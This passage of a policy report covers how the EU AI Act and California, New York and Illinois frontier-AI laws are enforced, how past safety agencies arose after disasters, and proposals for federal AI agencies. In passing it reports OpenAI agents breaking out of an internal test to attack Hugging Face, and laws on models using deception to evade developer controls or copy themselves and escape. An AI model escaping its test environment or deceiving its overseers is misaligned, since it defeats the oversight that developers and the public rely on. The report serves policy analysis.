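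On October 11 the Commission was still reviewing the companies' answers. It had not announced any breach of the safety rules, ordered a change to a model, or imposed a fine. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expected more orders to fix problems than large fines in the first year (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also has political reasons for caution, because President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July.

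Employees of AI developers can report violations to the AI Office anonymously, and companies that build products on another firm's model can complain to the office about that firm. The office hired 38 more people before enforcement began, and a panel of 60 scientists advises it.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Whether OpenAI had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face is disputed. The duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

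The main obstacle to applying the AI Act is its exclusion for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test, so the experts cited by Hardwareluxx consider the Act inapplicable. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act could apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as deliberately testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition probably doesn't fit the breakout, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have planned to test the agents on Hugging Face. The Commission would have a better case if any of the models involved was already on sale.

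Even if the Act applied, the break-in might not have been a "serious incident". The term covers only death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' public models and datasets. Under the stricter Code of Practice, signatories including OpenAI should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the Code is only a way of complying with the Act, so it cannot extend the Act to a test the Act excludes.

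Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the experts who disagree are right, Article 55 would apply too late to cover a developer losing control of a model in its own laboratory, the kind of accident that worries many researchers most. The developer would then have no duty under the AI Act to tell anyone.

### California's two offices

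SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Every large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it deals with a model that gets around oversight inside the company. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

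These summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office also receives reports of "critical safety incidents". Developers have 15 days to report an incident, but must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured. The office reviews the reports and may pass them on to other agencies. SB 53 does not let the office subpoena a developer, inspect a model or impose a fine.

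Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. He can sue if a developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The last ground is easier for him to prove than a similar case would be for the FTC, because he need not show that a broken safety promise mattered to a customer. SB 53 provides only for a penalty, but he might also be able to seek a court order by using a violation to support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

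Under this division of labour, the Office of Emergency Services may learn of a danger it cannot act on, and the attorney general may not hear of it, because the law allows but does not require the office to forward reports. Illinois avoided this problem by having developers report incidents to both.

Many incidents will never reach either office. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

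- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- a loss of control that kills or injures someone; or
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last item could have required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI could argue that the agents attacked the platform without deceiving the company, or that a hacking test was designed to produce such behaviour. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November under older consumer and nuisance laws.

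No penalty case under SB 53 seems to have become public so far. In early 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had not released its reporting system and was giving developers contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Incident reports and quarterly summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell how many developers have filed. The office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, starting on January 1, 2027.

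### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025 than it is now. That version required developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains. Hochul had already agreed with legislators to amend it, and the final text, which she signed in March 2026, follows California's law much more closely, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

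New York still differs from California on incident reports. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it has happened, so they cannot wait for an investigation to finish. Large developers must also register with the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's financial regulator. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failures in these filings, after notice and a hearing.

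New York has put more effort into enforcement than a law of this kind requires. It has opened a registration portal, and its attorney general announced a special AI unit on November 17. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and other capital, will evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. DIGIT can also write rules, but it probably could not use them to restore the release test that legislators removed.

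Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. From January 2027, it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The state does not examine the model's safety before accepting the statement.

Illinois's more important new requirement is an annual audit by an independent firm, starting in 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only the attorney general can enforce the law. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's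 was in force by early December 2026, so neither has an enforcement record.

### Safety plans that came before the laws

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any of these laws required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. In SB 53, California's legislature found that such frameworks were an established industry practice, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

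The laws therefore did not create the frameworks, though the prospect of legislation may have encouraged companies to write them, since the EU was negotiating the AI Act throughout 2023. The laws clearly did make it harder for a company to abandon its framework. A company could previously weaken its framework quietly or ignore it when a rival released a better model. In California, it must now publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and it can face a penalty for violating the version in force.

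The laws mostly build on what the leading developers already did, so those companies have had little reason to fight them. Anthropic sent representatives to the signing in Illinois. OpenAI had raised concerns about SB 53 but endorsed SB 315, and on the day the Illinois House passed that bill, it released a governance framework designed to match all three state laws. This support makes the laws easier to pass and enforce, but it also suggests that they require little beyond what these companies would have done anyway.

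### A plan that need not be a good one

Critics object that the state laws require developers to have and follow a plan, but do not require the plan to work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) confirmed that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures by developers, who must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework not to release any model that raises a beginner's chance of growing a dangerous virus by more than 10 percentage points. A rival promises to consider its test results and take whatever steps it judges appropriate. If the first developer releases a model that raises the chance by 12 points, it has broken its framework and can be fined up to $1 million. If the rival releases one that raises the chance by 50 points, it has probably still obeyed the law,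 provided that it described its tests honestly. Lawyers therefore have a reason to make every framework vague, because the law punishes the more careful company.

SB 53 limits this a little by requiring each framework to explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the developer chooses the thresholds. The fines are also small. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. A fine of that size would not persuade a developer to spend $1 billion on a precaution.

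Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and notices a falsified test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

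California considered going further. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after the industry objected. A draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators removed that requirement. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted in February 2026 that audits might return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

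The criticism applies less to the EU. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, not just to describe how they do it, and the AI Office can test a model and reject the safeguards. But developers that sign the Code of Practice set their own limits for acceptable risk, and the Act sets no figure to compare them with. The EU's stronger requirements will matter only if the AI Office is willing to tell a company that its limits are too loose.

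### Learning enough to write stricter rules

Supporters of the state laws reply that nobody yet knows what an adequate plan would contain. If a legislature had required "reasonable" protection against loss of control in 2025, a court might have found the duty as hard to enforce as the FTC's order against LabMD. Published frameworks let officials compare what companies do, and incident reports show which safeguards fail. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as first steps. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put those recommendations into law. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, expected it to lead to more disclosure, learning and legislation (New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*).

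Audits could speed up the learning, because an auditor sees documents that the public does not. TechNet, an industry group, objected that Illinois would require private firms to make highly subjective determinations (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). TechNet has a point, but the determinations are subjective largely because the law sets no safety standard. The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, but need not decide whether a developer that followed its framework perfectly was safe. After a few years, auditors will have compared several companies' methods and may be able to tell legislators which ones are worth requiring.

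Stricter proposals have already followed. Hochul is considering emergency shutdown mechanisms for out-of-control models, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). On November 18, California recommended new legislation that includes safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). Both proposals fit the supporters' prediction, though Congress could override the state laws first.

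It is less clear that the disclosure laws caused this. California made its recommendations before its first annual incident summary was due, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. The breaches of 2026 are a more likely cause, and the public learned of them from the victims and the developers, not from reports filed under SB 53. Legislators may also have to wait to learn from the filings themselves. Illinois will not publish its first incident summary until January 2029.

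## Whether safety agencies were created before or after disasters

The EU, California, New York and Illinois passed their AI laws before any AI catastrophe had happened. That would be unusual if legislatures regulated dangerous activities only after enough people had died, as people often say. History partly supports this claim, though much depends on what counts as a new regulator or a disaster.

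### A rule for sorting the cases

Here, a law creates a new agency if it sets up a public body with powers that no earlier body had. It grants new powers if it gives officials more authority without setting up such a body, and it is a reorganisation if it mainly moves existing powers around. A disaster is in the regulated activity only if that activity caused the deaths. For example, Congress put its first controls on shipments of pathogens into a law it passed after a truck bombing, so that disaster was outside the regulated activity. The delay is the time from the main disaster to the date of the law.

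| Law | Change | Disaster and deaths | In the regulated activity? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Act, 1838 | New powers | *Moselle* explosion, April 1838; about 150 | Yes | 10 weeks |
| Steamboat Act, 1852 | New agency | Several accidents, 1847–1852; more than 700 | Yes | Up to 5 years |
| Steamboat Act, 1871 | Reorganisation, some new powers | *Sultana* explosion, April 1865; up to 1,800 | Yes | Almost 6 years |
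| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | New powers | Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937; more than 100 | Yes | 8 months |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | New agency | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945; more than 100,000 | No, use in war | 12 months |
| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | New agency | Grand Canyon collision, June 1956; 128 | Yes | Almost 26 months |
| Drug Amendments, 1962 | New powers | Thalidomide, withdrawn in Germany in November 1961; thousands of children killed or disabled | Yes, but mostly abroad | 11 months |
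| Energy Reorganization Act, 1974 | Reorganisation | None comparable | – | – |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (UK), 1990 | New agency | None | – | – |
| Antiterrorism Act, 1996 (pathogen shipments) | New powers | Oklahoma City bombing, April 1995; 168 | No | 12 months |
| Bioterrorism Act, 2002 | New powers | Anthrax letters, autumn 2001; 5 | Yes | 8 months |

Seven of the eleven laws followed deaths in the regulated activity, but only two of those seven created a new agency. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the Federal Aviation Agency counts as new because no earlier body had controlled both civil and military air traffic, but it took over most of its staff from an older body.

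### Steamboats, 1838 and 1852

Repeated steamboat boiler explosions led Congress to pass its first safety law for a private industry, after it had considered the problem for 14 years (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, but the House bill that followed did not become law. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, and its researchers tested some by exploding them in a quarry. A bill for federal inspections failed in 1832.

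The Senate passed another bill in early 1838. On April 25 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people according to Langlois and colleagues and 136 according to Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* estimates that more than 300 passengers were aboard and 117 survived, which implies a higher toll than either. Disasters on two other steamboats killed more than 100 people each that spring. The *Moselle* explosion prompted the House to pass the bill, which had been written before the disaster, and it became law on July 7.

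*An act to provide for the better security of the lives* (1838), a U.S. steamboat law, was poorly designed. It had local judges appoint inspectors and made boat owners pay each inspector five dollars per inspection, but it set no standard for a sound boiler. It also tried to deter carelessness by punishing it after accidents. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence until the owner proved otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay them. Shavell later identified this as one of the weaknesses of liability.

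In 1852 Congress tried again and set up a federal inspection service. Its inspectors tested each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure, licensed engineers and pilots, and could order repairs at any time. Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect on explosions and that the 1852 law had a large one. Multiplying their projected explosion rates by their traffic estimates gives about 131 explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, but 47 occurred. The law may not explain the whole difference, because a pump that kept water in the boiler while a boat was docked had become common just before 1852. Explosions per mile travelled had also already fallen by almost 90% between 1825 and 1850.

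The number of deaths does not explain how quickly Congress acted. The steamboat *Sultana* had a legal capacity of 376 but was carrying more than 2,400 people, mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps, when it blew up in 1865. Congress took almost six years to respond.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a poisonous medicine it had never tested. The FDA had recommended replacing the 1906 drug law, and a senator introduced the first bill in 1933, according to LSU Law. To make its case, the agency collected products the old law allowed, including a radium tonic that killed people and an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman (FDA's *Part II*). Congress still did not pass the bill.

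In the summer of 1937, a salesman for S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee drug company, reported that customers wanted sulfanilamide, a treatment for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. The company's chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not toxicity, before shipping it around the country. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) puts the number of people it killed at 105, many of them children with sore throats.

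The FDA had no power to act against a drug just for being unsafe, so it seized Massengill's medicine for having the wrong name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal basis for recovering it. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. The FDA was determined to act and made do with an unsuitable statute, much as Commerce did when it used export controls against Fable 5.

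The disaster both sped up the bill and changed it. Supporters redrafted the bill after an official report on the deaths, and Roosevelt signed it eight months after the first deaths, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*. The section they added, which people now cite as a model for AI, required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The rest of the law came from five years of earlier drafting.

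Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had a less direct effect on the law. The FDA had already used the 1938 law to keep it off the American market. Congress passed a pending bill in 1962, but according to the Cato Institute (2024), its main changes concerned whether drugs worked, not whether they were safe. That is broadly right, although the law also stopped drugs from going on sale automatically if the FDA failed to object in time.

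### The Grand Canyon collision

On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The accident was a major factor in the creation of the Federal Aviation Agency, according to FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*. FAA's *Thunder From the Canyon* calls the collision a trigger that "had been cocked" since the end of the Second World War. President Eisenhower had already appointed Edward Curtis in February 1956 to plan the country's aviation facilities, according to *Air Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*. Air traffic had doubled between 1950 and 1955, and there had been 65 mid-air collisions. Controllers could not keep planes flying on instruments apart from planes flying by sight.

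Curtis recommended an independent agency in May 1957, and Congress set up a temporary board that August to modernise the airways. Congress created the permanent agency only after two more collisions, both between military and civilian aircraft, in the spring of 1958. Eisenhower asked for it on June 13 and signed the law on August 23, almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision and about three months after the last of the 1958 collisions. Airlines were also about to introduce jets, and preparing for them was part of the new agency's purpose (FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*), so Congress might have acted without another crash.

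### Anthrax and the register of laboratories

The first American controls on access to dangerous pathogens followed an incident that hurt nobody. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with white supremacist connections, ordered plague bacteria by post using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Owning plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress, which was already working on an antiterrorism law in response to the Oklahoma City bombing, added a section on shipments of pathogens.

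The resulting rules covered laboratories that sent or received listed pathogens after April 1997, but a laboratory that already had anthrax in its freezer could keep it without telling anyone. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Investigators had no complete list of who possessed the bacteria. Within weeks Congress made it a crime to possess such agents without a peaceful purpose. In June 2002 it required laboratories to register their stocks and required the government to check the people with access. These rules are now part of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers biological material but not AI models.

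The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a register of laboratories would not have stopped him, because his laboratory was already known to hold anthrax.

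### Acting without a disaster

Britain's embryology authority is the best example of a safety agency created before a disaster. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born healthy in 1978. In 1982 the government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which in 1984 recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos for research beyond 14 days. Parliament put both into law in 1990, and the authority began work in 1991.

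Several things made this work easier to regulate. Few clinics and laboratories did it, so licensing them all was practical. An inspector could check the 14-day limit without deciding when human life begins. Researchers also had a reason to want regulation, because in 1985 a bill to ban research on embryos had won an early vote in the House of Commons by a wide margin. That year two professional bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme, which showed that licensing worked before Parliament made it compulsory.

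AI has some of these advantages. Only a few companies train frontier models, and Britain and the United States already have voluntary testing. But nobody has found an equivalent of the 14-day limit for a model's knowledge of weapons. Parliament also took six years to turn Warnock's report into law, which worked partly because the basic question about embryos changed little in that time. Language models changed much more in the six years to December 2026, at the start of which the best-known model was GPT-3.

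Nuclear power is a more ambiguous case. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974, more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident. No civilian reactor had caused a disaster by then, although three men had died at a small Army reactor in 1961. But the new commission took over existing powers from the Atomic Energy Commission. Critics had complained that the older agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the 1973 oil embargo led Congress to reorganise the government's energy work. Federal control of nuclear technology dates from 1946, the year after the bombing of Hiroshima.

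In 1954, Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors but required them to get a licence first. No commercial reactor was operating in the United States yet, and the government controlled the fuel and most of the knowledge, so no established industry existed to resist the requirement. AI companies, by contrast, were selling models to millions of people before any legislature considered licensing them.

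The United States already had a nuclear safety regulator when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. A presidential commission blamed both the regulator and the operator, and concluded that the regulator, as it was then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. But because the regulator already existed, it could order changes at other reactors immediately, without waiting for Congress to create one.

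### Crisis as an explanation

A law's passage after a disaster does not show whether, or how, the disaster caused it. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) use the term "tragedy narrative" for the popular account in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with regulation. They take the 1938 drug law as their case. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, quote Carpenter and Sin's complaint that the idea is so widely held that it "remains virtually unexamined".

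Responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes have ranged from cosmetic changes to tighter standards and reorganised agencies (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*). In an earlier talk, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) listed four conditions that make a serious response more likely: officials had already worked on a reform that opponents blocked, the harm is severe and has clear villains and victims, the public feels that it could happen to them, and there are several crises rather than one. The steamboat, drug and aviation laws fit this list well. Balleisen also noted that the whole process often takes a decade or more. The delays in the table are much shorter because they measure only the final stage.

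A more serious problem is that the table includes only cases that ended with a law, so it can show how many of those laws followed a disaster but not how often disasters lead to laws. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose cases where regulation changed, and they suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as disasters that may not have led to significant new regulation. Their example of a major change without a crisis is the Acid Rain Program of 1990. Congress took nearly 20 years to pass a bill introduced after the excursion ship *Eastland* rolled over in Chicago in 1915, killing 812 people.

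Coincidence also makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The 65 mid-air collisions before 1956 amount to about 11 a year, or 2.7 every three months. If they happened at random, the chance of at least one in any given three months was:

1 − e^(−2.7) ≈ 0.93

Collisions were so frequent in the early 1950s that an aviation law passed on almost any date would have followed a recent one. Accidents as deadly as the one over the Grand Canyon were rare, so coincidence is a much weaker explanation for a law that followed one. The better evidence that disasters prompt legislation comes from bills that had failed for years and then passed within months of a disaster, as in 1838 and 1938.

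### Smaller accidents as warnings

Most of these disasters had smaller predecessors. The *Aetna* and the *Helen McGregor* exploded before the *Moselle*, and Harris bought his plague bacteria six years before the anthrax letters. Legislators learned something from the early accidents even when they passed no law, and one of those accidents led directly to the Franklin Institute's experiments.

The AI incidents of 2026 could serve the same purpose for loss of control, and members of Congress have already drafted bills in response. But they are a weak stimulus by Balleisen's criteria, because nobody died in the Hugging Face incident and few voters have used the platform. AI-enabled biological weapons may offer even less warning, since an attacker who fails to grow a virus may leave no evidence that an AI model helped him.

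### Laws written in a hurry

Some critics of crisis lawmaking worry less about delay than about the laws legislators write when the public is angry. Legislators may regulate the last accident and overlook the next one, or grant powers that nobody has thought through. For example, after the *Titanic* sank in 1912 without enough lifeboats, reformers demanded more of them, and the owners of the *Eastland* added lifeboats weeks before it capsized. The historian George Hilton later argued that the extra weight high on an already unstable ship made it roll over.

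Winter and Bullock apply this worry to AI. They expect governments to eventually regulate a technology with such military importance, and they warn that an unprepared government could regulate it badly, harming the industry without protecting the public. People who dislike regulation therefore have a reason to want competent officials in place early.

Preparation doesn't guarantee a good law. Congress discussed steamboat safety for 14 years and paid for experiments before it passed an ineffective law in 1838, yet it wrote the most important part of the 1938 drug law within months of the deaths that prompted it. Steamboats became safer after legislators saw that the first law had failed and replaced it, but hundreds more people died in the meantime.

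### Disasters that allow no second attempt

Every legislature in the table survived the disaster it was responding to. Suppose that a legislature acts only after three serious accidents, and that each accident has a 2% chance of being one from which society cannot recover. The chance that at least one of the three is unrecoverable is:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%

If the chance for each accident is 20%, the result is 49%. These numbers are invented, but they show why learning from accidents might be a reckless way to regulate AI. It was tolerable for steamboats because a boiler explosion could kill only people on or near the boat.

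Winter and Bullock accept the logic of this argument but doubt that it settles what to do, partly because authoritarian states may continue AI research if democracies restrict it. That objection is weaker against giving an agency the power to demand test results and to block a particular release, because neither power would halt research in general.

Recovery also depends on whether the source of harm can be withdrawn. The FDA and its helpers recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide, and the rest killed more than 100 people. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published model weights or an epidemic.

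## A new AI agency or wider powers for existing regulators

A legislature that wants a dangerous model stopped before release can create an AI agency to do it, or give existing regulators more power and leave each to deal with AI in its own field. Four American proposals from 2026 take different approaches, and none had become law by December 4.

### Regulators that already know their fields

The FDA can judge whether a program that reads X-rays misses tumours, and a banking regulator can judge whether a lending model breaks credit law. Both have inspectors, lawyers and a long record of decisions that companies can use to plan. A new agency would need years to hire such staff and build such a record.

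In March 2023, British ministers decided to rely on existing regulators instead of creating a new one for AI. They published a white paper with five principles for AI, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked regulators to apply them, but did not put the principles into law.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) broadly supports this approach but warns that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical staff to carry it out. Some uses of AI, such as educational software, had no regulator. The government had set aside £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills, compared with £400 million for its AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade.

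More money would not solve the problem of general-purpose models, which belong to no sector. A banker, a doctor and a virologist may all use the same chatbot. The financial regulator can examine how the bank uses it and the medical regulator can examine how the doctor does, but neither is responsible for what the virologist could learn from it about making a disease spread.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to legislate on the most powerful AI models. Press reports that September, cited by the Tony Blair Institute, described a bill that would make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers. The think tank did not want the AI Safety Institute to become a regulator, because developers might then trust it less, but accepted that Britain might eventually need a separate regulator for frontier AI. The government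 does not seem to have introduced the bill.

### Tutt's FDA for algorithms and Altman's licence

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early case for a new agency in "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017). He thought that courts and prosecutors would be unable to deal with complex algorithms, and proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm, keep the dangerous ones off the market until trials showed that they were safe and effective, and require disclosures or restrict how people used them. Tutt compared learning algorithms to drugs because even their makers may be unable to predict their effects without testing.

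The comparison with drug approval has limits. A company seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular illness, so a trial can test whether the drug works. A general-purpose model has no particular use to test, and its developer may change it every few weeks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, that an agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. IBM's Christina Montgomery told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI instead. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would easily outwit an agency without enough money and scientists.

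Altman's company would have been among the first to get a licence, and smaller rivals might have struggled to afford one. Two years later, in May 2025, he was less keen. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a European-style system of prior approval, he said it would be disastrous.

The best reason for a single agency is that few people can test a frontier model properly, and dividing them among a dozen regulators would waste their skills. An agency that inspected several companies' models could also notice a weakness they all shared. But it might be slow. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, and a leading AI developer may release several models in that time. An agency that oversees a handful of very rich companies may also come to depend on them for information and staff, and so go easy on them. Duplicating other regulators' work is a smaller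 worry if the agency deals only with catastrophic risk, since no federal regulator has that job now.

### The view that neither is needed

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) advised the White House science office in 2025 to rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while it gathered evidence. Its argument rests on what economists call option value. A government that waits can still write a rule later, with better information, but a bad early rule may be hard to undo.

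ICLE points to the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. Congress barred most rules on the safety of people aboard private spacecraft until the industry had more experience, unless a serious accident happened first. Passengers had to accept the risks in writing. But companies needed a licence for each launch, and the aviation regulator could enforce safety standards to protect everyone else. The act is a poor precedent for leaving catastrophic AI risk unregulated, because the people an AI-made virus might kill are more like the public on the ground than the passengers.

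### Regulating the company instead of the model

The law has to define whom it covers, whether a new agency or an existing regulator enforces it. Most frontier AI laws do this by the amount of computing used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose covering companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier AI.

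They object to computing thresholds mainly because training no longer accounts for most of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Lawyers would also have to decide whether to count repeated work twice when a training run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, and whether to count the computing that generated artificial training data.

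A law aimed at companies can also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. The weakness is that a small firm training a specialised model on virus genomes might spend too little for the law to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave such narrow systems out of their proposal.

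### Four proposals for federal law

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte, combines both approaches. Democrat Lori Trahan is among its cosponsors. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler proposed the American AI Security Act, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Anthropic wrote the fourth proposal and circulated it among lawmakers in October.

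| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with more duties for richer companies | Developers of "covered" foundation models, under Commerce rules | Developers of AI above 10^25 operations, and anyone building superintelligence | Developers of the most powerful models |
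| Which harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Serious cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Superintelligence, and traits that could lead to it | Mass casualties or severe economic harm |
| Before or after harm | Both | Before release | Before development and before release | Before release |
| Information the government can get | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and expert assessments | The model, its training details, safety tests and release plans | Development plans, and monitoring at every stage | Test findings and independent evaluations |
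| What it can order | Suspension or limits on development, release or internal use | Changes before release | A pause, removal of dangerous abilities, destruction of superintelligence | No release |
| Who is in charge | The commerce secretary and a new under secretary | The National Security Agency (NSA), with Commerce writing the rules | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Federal authorities |

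The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of requirements. Every company with a model above the threshold must report serious incidents and publish its risk assessments. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also follow a published safety framework and pay for an annual audit. If its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its AI spending exceeds $10 billion, it must hire a licensed expert body, called an independent verification organization, to judge whether its precautions are good enough. The state laws in force or due to take effect in January do not require this outside judgment.

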